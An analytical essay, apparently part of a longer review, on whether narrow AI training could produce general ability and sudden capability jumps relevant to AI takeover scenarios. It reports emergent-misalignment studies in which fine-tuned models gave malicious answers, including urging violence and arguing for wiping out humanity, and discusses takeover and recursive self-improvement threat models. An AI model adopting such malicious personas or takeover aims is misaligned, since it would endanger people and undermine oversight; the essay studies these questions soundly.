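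So training on games helped slightly more than training on mathematics, even on puzzles that need a direct answer rather than a series of moves. But the puzzles were closely related to the training tasks, and some were games. The changes in performance on competition mathematics and repairs to real software were inconclusive.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write new two-player games, starting from three simple ones that *SPIRAL* (2025) had used to improve reasoning. The results support the case for variety. With the amount of training fixed, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 raised the average score on 13 reasoning tests from 59.1 to 63.5 per cent. Adding more examples from the same families stopped helping after about 1,000 recorded games.

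But most of the improvement came from imitating a larger model. The small model began at 45.5 per cent, reached 62.5 after learning from the larger model's play and written reasoning, and gained another 2.4 points by playing against itself. When Li and colleagues trained it on the moves without the reasoning, it scored 28.8 per cent, far below where it started. The small model apparently needed the larger model's explanations, which drew on that model's own broad training. The benefit of games also varied between models. One from the French company Mistral scored 47.9 per cent after training on games and 53.7 after training on ordinary reasoning problems.

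A program can't check most of the work in a takeover, such as persuading an official or choosing a research direction, the way it can check who won a board game. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training on tasks that a program can check with training on open-ended conversation, where a second model scored the answers. Training on conversation improved mathematics and code nearly as much as mathematics training did. But training with automatic checks soon stopped improving performance on open-ended tasks, whatever prompts the researchers used.

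This result counts against the idea that a model can become generally capable just by practising proofs and programs. It counts less against *AI 2027*, which assumes that models will be able to judge vague work well enough to train on it. The experiment used small models, with 3 to 8 billion adjustable values, that answered without extended reasoning. Much larger models might transfer more of what they learn to other subjects. Published scores for those models can't settle this, because leading developers train on many subjects at once, so it is hard to tell which training caused which gain.

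Developers can also get breadth without much transfer by training on more things. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) tested whether models could learn to revise a conclusion after losing the evidence for it. Training in one domain did not reliably improve this skill in others, even though it sounds very general. Training on several domains in turn improved performance across them, with some forgetting. The automated coders in *AI 2027* rely partly on this approach. It could work, but someone has to create exercises and a way of scoring them for each missing skill, so it gives no reason to expect general ability to arrive overnight.

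### Why emergent misalignment is not a gain in ability

Narrow training can change a model's behaviour far outside the training subject. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included suggestions of violence as a way to make quick cash and arguments for wiping out humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

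Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models trained on insecure code for an educational purpose did not show the effect, so insecure code alone doesn't explain it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found similar misalignment in models trained on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

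A few thousand pieces of bad code can make a model malicious about everything, but this doesn't show that a few thousand pieces of excellent code could make it competent at everything. A language model doesn't need any new skill to sound like a villain, because its original training text is full of villains. Wang and colleagues used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, and found one that they labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned versions. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code.

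Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning brings out something already present in the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. Their predictions accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation. They also warn that some of the change may come from the model forgetting its earlier safety training, which again requires no new ability.

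Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then directly measured their ability to answer science questions, solve arithmetic problems and follow instructions. The average change for each model ranged from a loss of 6.7 percentage points to a gain of 1.3. All eight models also became less coherent, though Qwen3.8-27B only barely did. It also showed almost no emergent misalignment, possibly because its unusual design meant that the fine-tuning method changed less of the model.

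Emergent misalignment is better evidence that an AI system could have a motive to take over than that narrow training could give it general ability. A small mistake in training could change how a capable system behaves in many situations, but the system has to get its capability from somewhere else.

### Drexler's specialised services

Even strong transfer need not produce a single general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that advanced AI could instead be a growing collection of services. One might translate documents, another design circuits and another test software, while others developed new services on demand. Together they could do whatever a superintelligent agent could do, including AI research. No service would need broad goals or a reason to keep running after finishing its task.

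Part of Drexler's argument is practical. A hospital that wants a system to read X-rays gains nothing if the system can also trade shares, and a system with one defined task is easier to test. Drexler accepted that AI could become extremely capable, but he disputed that all this capability must end up in one agent, an assumption that both Branwen's story and *AI 2027* depend on. His objection to the generality claim would therefore hold even if AI progress were very fast.

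The usual reply is that general tools have often beaten specialised ones. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, set new records on seven of eight standard tests of language modelling, beating systems built for those particular tests without training on the data that came with any of them. The developer of a general model can also spread the cost of training over every use, while the maker of a specialised model must recover its costs from one market. And many jobs require more than one kind of knowledge. Someone drafting a contract for a software project needs to understand both law and software, and passing the work between two specialists creates delays and mistakes.

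This reply has limits. AlphaZero, often listed among the general tools that won, beat a chess program that experts had tuned by hand. Its win is evidence for general methods but not for general systems, because each trained copy was a specialist. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was also a specialist. A general model can also use specialised programs, as a person uses a calculator, so both can succeed.

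The leading models of 2026 are broad, which counts against a future made up mostly of separately trained specialists. It counts less against Drexler's more important point about agency, because a broad model can still do one limited job at a time for whoever asks, with no plan that lasts beyond the job. Relying on this for safety is risky because people may choose to build something else. Developers are already working hard on agents that can pursue a goal for days, and having safe services does not stop anyone from connecting them into an agent.

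### A test for any claim of transfer

Anyone who reads that training on one thing produced ability at another can ask five questions.

1. **What could the system do before?** The scores before and after should come from the same test under the same conditions, and a very low starting score may only mean that the answers were in the wrong form.
2. **What else did the training supply?** The gain may come from a stronger model's explanations, or from any extra training at all, and only a comparison group can rule this out.
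3. **How different are the new tasks?** Puzzles resemble games much more than running a company does. The hardest case is a task with no automatic check.
4. **What got worse?** An average over reasoning tests will miss a loss in following instructions.
5. **Does it happen with a different model?** Qwen and Gemma show why one is not enough.

GlyphBench does well on the first two because it compares the game-trained copy with both the original and copies trained on other subjects using the same recipe. It does less well on the third, and its transfer result comes from a single model.

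A takeover scenario requires a far larger gain in ability than a few extra points on puzzles. Suppose that, in one scenario, a model becomes a superhuman negotiator because it was trained on code. Evidence for this would require a model whose later training included no negotiation, tests against skilled human negotiators before and after the training on code, and a gain large enough to surpass the best of them. None of the experiments with mathematics, code or games comes close to this. A developer who wanted a superhuman negotiator would do better to train one on negotiation, and the scenario would then have to specify who sets up that training, how they score it and how long it takes.

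## Testing whether ability could jump suddenly

The gains in the transfer experiments were small and uneven, which suggests that a narrow system would gain general ability slowly, if at all. Branwen's story avoids this objection because its system gains general ability overnight, in one training run, before any cycle of self-improvement begins.

Ability has already jumped suddenly within one system's training, when AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours. But Stockfish was already far better than any human, so the best chess in the world improved only a little. A jump during one system's training changes the world only if nothing nearly as good existed before. Anyone who proposes a sudden jump therefore has to explain both why the system improves so fast and why nobody built a slightly weaker one first.

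### The 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate.

Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement combining a few new insights with published ones to build an AI that could reprogram itself. He thought intelligence depended mostly on architecture, the general methods by which a mind learns, and that architecture depended mostly on deep insights. If so, the team that found the last insight needed could pull far ahead of everyone else. He expected the AI's rise to take weeks or hours, but thought his argument would still hold if it took two years.

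The jump in this scenario came mostly from self-improvement, but Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) also lists causes that don't need it. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA and have broadly similar brains, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. Yudkowsky took this as a slight hint that a few final changes can make a mind far more powerful. An AI might also suddenly get more hardware, by renting it or by taking over badly defended computers. He guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make a middling system only ten times faster at improving things, which would still be a large gain.

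Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a few great insights could put a small team far ahead of the world, this team should have managed it, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have saved it, because good tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He thought minds were like cities in this respect. A city works well mostly because people got many details right, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce a vastly better New York.

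Hanson and Yudkowsky both now look wrong about something important. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, and he admired Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Neural networks trained on raw text have since far surpassed Cyc. Yudkowsky rejected neural networks and expected a well-designed AI to need little data or hardware, but today's models need enormous amounts of both. Hanson did foresee that AI would have to inherit much of what humanity already knows, which is roughly what training on the internet achieves. The leading developers have also stayed within months of one another, which supports his doubt that one project would get far ahead.

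### Why a slightly worse version usually comes first

Hanson also expected AI to begin with uploaded human brains, which seems less likely now. As Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the researcher Paul Christiano became the leading defender of gradual progress. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He expects that somebody will therefore build an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one, and that it will transform the economy and the balance of military power before the incredibly intelligent one arrives.

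Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growing by 19 per cent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would involve much faster growth than the world economy's current rate of about 3 per cent. AI capability could still rise quickly in a takeoff that is slow by this measure, if factories and power stations, and therefore the economy, took longer to catch up.

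Yudkowsky replied that an AI with 19 of the 20 key insights need not have 95 per cent of the ability (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). An engine missing only its crankshaft produces no useful power. Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill at building technology. AI developers are always looking for useful abilities, so they should find the easy improvements early.

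This answer is persuasive when thousands of researchers are competing to improve the same kind of system, because anyone who finds part of an improvement has good reason to use it immediately. It is much weaker for an approach that almost everyone ignores.

### How often technology has jumped

The research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 technological trends in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The researchers extrapolated each trend from past data and measured how many years early each new result came. For example, if a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, it has made a century of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. They counted a jump of at least ten years as substantial and one of at least a hundred as large. They also judged whether the past trend was regular enough for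 the jump to be clear.

| | Substantial | Large | Large and clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic of the ten events in the last column. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from around 0.5 to 2 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, and in 1945 nuclear weapons raised that to about 4,500 times.

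So large jumps do happen, but the table's rate of 32 per cent (12 trends out of 38) is not an estimate of AI's chance of one. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so their rates are upper bounds. The jumps were also concentrated in features that people don't necessarily care much about. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports an average of 4.6 jumps for trends in product features, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 for all the others. One of the ten events was the *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, which ran at a loss for years. The size of that jump also depends on which curve ship sizes were following. If it was the accelerating curve that fits the warships of the time, the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years early rather than 400.

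Sceptics of gradual progress make the opposite complaint. A reader of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that choosing a convenient measure and period can hide a real break, such as nuclear weapons. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* rejects the whole approach, arguing that a prediction should rest on what would cause the event, and that extending a trend without a causal reason tells us little.

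The survey included two AI trends, the ratings of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, and neither jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress. But ten years is a very coarse threshold for AI. The arrival of a model five years early would be one of the most important events in the history of the field, yet this method would not count it.

The most useful finding for AI may be that sharp changes in the speed of progress tended to accompany jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change of speed coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would suggest faster progress afterwards, rather than a pause while everyone catches up.

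### How smooth progress can look abrupt

Aeroplanes caused one of the ten large jumps, in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, even though they improved gradually. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a fast ocean liner. Over the next 16 years planes gained speed and range, but none could fly the 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. When one did, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, so years of gradual progress showed up in the crossing record all at once.

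On tasks with many steps, a small improvement at each step can also cause a large jump in the overall success rate. Suppose a task has 50 steps and all of them have to be right. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.90 completes the whole task about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.90^50 ≈ 0.005). At 0.95 it succeeds about 8 per cent of the time, and at 0.99 about 60 per cent. A test that scores single steps would show an improvement of only nine percentage points from 0.90 to 0.99, even though the model has gone from useless to worth using for someone who needs the whole task done.

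This calculation assumes that a mistake on one step doesn't affect the others and that the model never corrects its mistakes. Allowing for corrections makes a jump easier. If a model that gets 90 per cent of steps right learns to notice and correct nine in ten of its mistakes, it will get 99 per cent right. That one skill would raise its success rate on the whole task from 0.5 per cent to 60 per cent, without a cycle of self-improvement.

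Researchers have argued about whether such sudden gains are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network) scored close to zero, with no sign of the sharp improvement that came at that size.

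Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent jumps in ability to the way tests were scored. On a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposed jumps appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly right answer. When they gave partial credit in arithmetic, scores rose steadily instead of jumping.

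Their explanation covers many cases but probably not all. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text. On several tests, scores stayed at chance until prediction passed a certain quality and then began to rise, even when the scoring gave partial credit. But some of these jumps are predictable. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that an ability appeared earlier when they gave small models extra training on the task. In some cases, this let them forecast when the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

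Sudden change can also happen within one training run. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a tiny network on clock arithmetic. It memorised the training examples, failed on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly got them right. The researchers found that the mechanism for solving the problem had been forming gradually inside the network well before its scores on new examples improved.

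A log of test scores can miss a change that is already under way, so HQU's leap at three in the morning is less fanciful than it first appears. But every jump in these studies was in a limited skill or on a particular test. General ability would jump only if many skills crossed their thresholds together, or if they all depended on one missing skill. That skill could plausibly be the ability to check one's own work, though this alone would not teach a model the law, medicine or salesmanship it had never learned.

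### Byrnes's argument for a brain-like algorithm

If nearly everyone in AI is improving the same kind of system, a large surprise is most likely to come from a different kind. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, revives the phrase "brain in a box in a basement", which Yudkowsky used in the 2011 debate for an AI built by a small team. Byrnes thinks much the same scenario could happen without self-improvement.

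He starts from the human brain. It runs on about 20 watts, and people used it to invent farming, algebra and rockets without examples to copy. Language models learn largely by imitating what people wrote, and he thinks they lack the brain's way of working things out. He also thinks this method is fairly simple, partly because the cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to use similar machinery for vision, language and planning. If so, researchers might need only a few ideas to reproduce it. A single chip might also be enough to match one person.

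The jump comes from how such a system would compare with language models. A language model is useful early because it picks up human knowledge ready-made. A system that has to work everything out for itself would look worse than a language model until it was extremely good at working things out, and by then it would be close to superhuman. Byrnes guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. Byrnes's answer to Christiano is that the slightly worse versions would exist, but hardly anyone would use, fund or notice them.

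The brain shows that such an algorithm is possible, but not how hard it is to find. People have studied brains for more than a century without finding it. Hanson pointed out in 2008 that a baby's genes already supply a good deal of information about which patterns to look for. A defender can correctly reply that this information must be compact, since the human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to select it.

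New methods also tend to work poorly at first and need many refinements, as Hanson said of Engelbart's tools. The refinements might take years, during which others could notice and copy them. The range of human ability may also be wide enough that an AI would take a long time to cross it. Chess programs took about 30 years to go from the level of a club amateur to beating the world champion.

AlphaZero complicates this last objection, because with a better learning method it crossed the same range in hours. It could do so because a computer can play millions of perfectly simulated games of chess. An AI learning to run a company or develop a drug would need experience that no simulator can supply. However fast it learned, it would have to wait for much of that experience, because customers take time to respond and laboratory experiments take time to run.

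In 2026, systems built on language models solved famous mathematical problems whose solutions nobody had written down. Training that starts with imitation can therefore lead to original work, at least where a computer can check the answer. This weakens the case that very high ability requires a new kind of algorithm, though it doesn't make such an algorithm less powerful if somebody finds one. Nothing measured so far shows that anyone is close to finding one. A sceptic can fairly call the scenario speculative, but smooth progress in language models does not refute it, because the scenario concerns a system built on a different kind of algorithm.

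### The record through 2026

Broad measures of AI ability show progress speeding up but no large, sudden jump. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 20 points in about fourteen months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and another 16 points over roughly the same length of time between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but a jump of several years' progress would be visible even among them. Epoch AI found that the index began rising nearly twice as fast in spring 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason at length. METR estimates that Anthropic is now progressing at about twice its historical rate, which is also an acceleration rather than a single jump.

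This is good evidence that AI progress doesn't normally come in huge jumps. It is much weaker evidence about what a new model will be able to do in the world, partly because a single score hides unevenness across tests. In a simple average of 41 tests, a model that went from 0 to 100 per cent on one test would gain only 2.4 points. Epoch's index is not a simple average, but it can hide a jump in the same way.

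Many important outcomes also depend on crossing a threshold. One wrong step invalidates a proof, and a hacker who gets past nine of ten defences still hasn't reached the files. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the hardest simulated company network, while the later GPT-6 Astra got through in every completed run. A company's security staff could not have predicted this change from the difference between the two models' index scores.

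*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* describes Yudkowsky's favourite example of a threshold, the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team built it in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. A chain reaction would die out if each fission caused fewer than one further fission on average, and grow if each caused more than one. Each layer raised this average only slightly, but Fermi had calculated that it would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. The team could prepare because it knew which quantity to measure and where the threshold was. AI developers can sometimes identify such a quantity and its threshold for a single skill, as Snell and colleagues did, but nobody has a comparable quantity for general ability.

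A sudden jump in a system's ability need not change society equally suddenly. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk from the AI as Normal Technology project, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The talk accepts that a future discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement, could overturn the project's wider view of AI. The point about jobs is strong, because employers have to reorganise their work around a new system before it can replace anyone. It is less reassuring about hacking, because a system that can break into a network does not need the network's owner to adopt it first.

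## Testing whether an AI good mainly at AI research could build a general one

The people who built today's language models were mostly specialists in machine learning. Few of them could diagnose an illness or draft a contract, but they built systems that help with both. An AI system that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at everything else might likewise invent training methods that make its successor good at the rest. This would not require its own skills to transfer to other fields or its ability to increase suddenly.

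The strongest current form of the claim that narrow ability leads to general ability is that an AI good mainly at AI research could build a general one. It is the strongest partly because AI agents already do some AI research. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published at the end of November 2026, agents at the leading companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

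### Patel's argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, makes the case at length. Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he expected AI systems to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

He starts by observing that models improve fastest where a computer can check the results. In 2023 they could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

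He argues that AI research also has results that a computer can check. The most important is held-out loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not train on. Later in November, Patel (2026) answered critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* and suggested several more. Developers could measure how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. They could also train a model only on text from before 1700 and see how quickly it works out general relativity.

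Models may still lack an ability that good research needs. Patel quotes Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so a long list of proved conjectures is of little use to them unless it leads to new concepts. An AI company wants a recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter, and it will use one that nobody can explain. Patiently trying known ideas in new combinations is therefore far more useful to the company. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which researchers published in 2017. Its main ingredient was already familiar, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas has explained to him how people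 could have invented the design two years earlier.

Patel argues that better AI research could improve AI in other fields because learning methods spread. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, and it proved just as good at predicting ordinary text and generating images. Developers worked out how to train reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and those models are now useful in many other fields. An AI system that found the next such method could give its successor skills that it lacked itself. Patel expects this to produce as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. He considers GPT-6 narrow because it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos, yet it does nearly everything better than GPT-3 did.

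Weak transfer between subjects within a model doesn't refute Patel's argument, because he is describing a method that developers can apply separately to each subject. The experiments with mathematics training measured what a single model learned from one subject.

His history is selective, though, because people remember the translation method that also worked in other fields and forget the ones that only improved translation. In each field, a general method also needs suitable text to learn from, or answers that a program can check.

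### Who defines the measure?

Cindy Wu objected in a reply to Patel on X that "climbing a metric involves defining it". Someone has to turn a vague aim, such as good judgement, into a score that a model cannot raise by cheating. Wu thinks this is most of the work of building general AI, and that it requires data and training exercises that Patel assumes AI will supply.

Patel paid for a study by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in initial training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because people found better ways to filter text and generate artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise in any other subject, so an AI system good only at machine learning might be able to do it too.

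This answers Wu's objection for initial training, where held-out loss already provides a real measure. It is a weaker answer for skills that held-out loss measures poorly. For example, a model might predict the text of project reports very well and still be unable to keep a project on schedule.

Published research on self-improvement mostly supports Wu about how much depends on the measure. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers. Models that train on their own output improve at mathematics and code, where something outside the model can check the answers, and do worse where nothing can. Improvement is broadly greater where the check is stronger. Formal proof checkers are the strongest kind of check, and a model's opinion of its own work is the weakest. The survey also identifies the problem of choosing what deserves checking, which a better checker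 would not solve. Most of the papers are less than a year old, and AI companies don't publish everything they do, so the survey is a better guide to published results than to what is possible.

### Reed's argument from practice

Tom Reed (2026) goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He accepts that AI may fully automate AI research, but denies that general superintelligence would soon follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. He argues that a data centre full of automated researchers, cut off from the economy, would raise its test scores and appear to be approaching superintelligence, but its systems would perform worse outside the laboratory than those scores suggested.

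Reed's first premise is that AI systems become good at what they practise. He cites Mechanize, a company that makes training exercises, which says one engineer spends a week building an exercise to fix one observed failing. Reed asks why companies are paying for this work if general methods are about to make it unnecessary.

He then argues that for most work there is nothing to practise on. The internet has plenty of writing about negotiation and management, but almost no step-by-step records of people doing them. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Even a model that needed only a thousandth as much data could not learn from data that do not exist.

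The obvious solution is to simulate the missing experience, but Reed doubts that researchers shut in a data centre could tell a good simulation from a bad one. Even in programming, he says, maintainers of real software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. More speculatively, he argues, crediting the economist Friedrich Hayek, that what customers want becomes known only when they choose, so no simulator could contain that information beforehand, however intelligent its designer.

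Reed and Patel both think better data explains much of AI's progress, but they draw opposite conclusions. Patel infers that machine-learning researchers, human or artificial, can keep improving the data. Reed infers that clever algorithms have achieved less than people suppose. Each could be right about different skills. Better filtering helps a model learn what the internet already records, but it can't supply records of negotiations that nobody wrote down.

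People are the best counterexample to Reed's view, since they often start a job with no record of how to do it and become competent within months. Automated researchers might find a learning method that does the same, and their system could then pick up the missing skills quickly after leaving the laboratory. Reed replies that the researchers could not tell which of two learning methods was better without testing both on a wide range of real problems. Patel's test with unfamiliar video games partly answers this, because developers can hold back many games and measure how fast each method learns them. But someone would still have to show that a method that learns games quickly would also learn, say, hospital management quickly. In the GlyphBench experiment, training on a hundred games only slightly improved performance on puzzles much like the games.

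Reed's argument has two further limits. First, it concerns how long it takes to collect experience of real work, and AI companies gain that experience all the time because they sell their models while they do research. Reed himself says that superintelligence is possible and that the world will almost certainly look very different in 50 years. Second, a takeover may not require skill at everything. A system could become superb at breaking into computers, which has a clear test of success, without ever managing a company. Reed's argument most weakens scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which the decisive system has to win over officials and run factories.

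### How much of research AI can speed up

In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that the loop would run fast enough. He thinks AI can automate too narrow a part of research to produce a huge acceleration when each further step in capability takes exponentially more resources. Adding more agents in parallel brings diminishing returns. Building a strong model also takes chips, money and agreement among colleagues, which AI does much less to speed up.

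Lambert expects the cycle of designing and running experiments to become ten times faster soon, but he does not expect the same of forming hypotheses and building intuition. Research as a whole can get close to ten times faster only if AI speeds up nearly all of the work. In a hypothetical project where experiments take half of the time, making them ten times faster cuts the total time to 55 per cent of what it was, so research speeds up only 1.8 times. If experiments take 80 per cent of the time, research speeds up 3.6 times.

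Researchers who build these systems disagree about how soon that will happen. Patel (2026) interviewed three of them in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, said that a model which writes far more code than a person still doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive, because its weak spots and poor judgement hold the work back. Beren Millidge of Zyphra described a future in which AI masters every task that people turn into a benchmark but still disappoints in the real world. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent. According to a summary Lambert had GPT-6 Astra write, Schulman expected AI to make researchers ten times as productive in about two years, and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten expected it in five to ten. O'Neill's reason was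 the difficulty of absorbing information and deciding which experiment to run next.

Lambert says a fundamental breakthrough that took imagination would change his mind, which makes his position easier to test than most sceptical ones. His objection doesn't rule out an AI that speeds up AI research enormously, and Reed's question about the other skills would apply again if one were built.

### A loop that runs on narrow ability alone

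Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by splitting AI capability into narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, and broad capability, which produces value in the rest of the economy. Better algorithms can raise both, but whether algorithmic progress keeps speeding itself up depends only on narrow capability and on how quickly good ideas run out.

Whether broad capability accelerates as well depends on its elasticity with respect to algorithmic efficiency, which is the percentage by which broad capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent and other inputs stay fixed. This elasticity can be called the pass-through. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency grows by 2 per cent a month, then by 4 per cent and then by 8. If the pass-through stays at 0.5, broad capability grows by 1, 2 and then 4 per cent a month, so it accelerates too. If the pass-through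 falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to 0.08, broad capability grows by 1, 0.8 and then 0.64 per cent a month, so the system's other abilities improve more and more slowly while AI research accelerates.

The condition for broad acceleration therefore has an extra term, the percentage change in the pass-through for each 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency. If the pass-through is constant, the term is zero and both kinds of capability accelerate together. If it is falling, the term is negative, and the research loop has to be that much stronger before broad capability accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues suggest it might fall because ordinary scaling could be enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms, while a lack of data holds the system back in other practical work. Reed in effect defends that possibility at length.

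Cunningham and colleagues argue that the pass-through has been roughly constant for AI capability as a whole. This supports Patel, but they measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Reed objects that benchmark scores can rise without a matching rise in the ability to do real work. They also call their clean division a strong simplification. A real narrow acceleration would probably cover most tasks that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and might later spill over into others. Even without spillover, it could produce a system that was dangerous in a few ways despite being useless for most tasks.

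### Why progress may come in spurts

Acceleration can also run out within AI research, because AI will help with some parts of building a model more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show this with a case in which training depends on two processes. Let A1 be the efficiency of a process that AI cannot improve, A2 the efficiency of one that it can, and A the overall efficiency. If the two processes' computing costs add up, then

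1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed, so the formula adds the computation that the two processes need. Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of computation, 10 for the process AI can't improve and 90 for the one it can. AI first doubles A2, the efficiency of the process it can improve, in eight months, and each later doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before.

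| Doublings of A2 | Months for this doubling | Total computation needed | Average rise in A per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 8.0 | 55.0 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 6.0 | 32.5 | 9.2% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 21.3 | 9.9% |
| 4 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12.8 | 8.2% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 11.4 | 6.3% |

AI improves A2 faster and faster throughout, but overall progress speeds up for only about a year and a half and then slows down, because the 10 units that AI can't reduce make up a growing share of the total. Overall efficiency can never rise more than tenfold, however much A2 improves. The example also overstates progress, since in the full model slower overall progress would slow the AI that is improving A2.

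During that first year and a half, an observer who saw only overall progress could not have told a temporary spurt from the start of an explosion. The acceleration that companies now report could also be either one. It would help to know which parts of the training process AI is improving, and how much of the total cost the other parts account for.

Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, its use of that capacity can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs, which take many. Rapid progress that had stalled could resume if AI learned to improve the process that was holding it back. The model therefore gives a sceptic reason to expect pauses, but not to think that any particular pause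 will be permanent.

### What happened when AI systems tried to do the research

Three groups tested AI systems on different parts of AI research in 2026.

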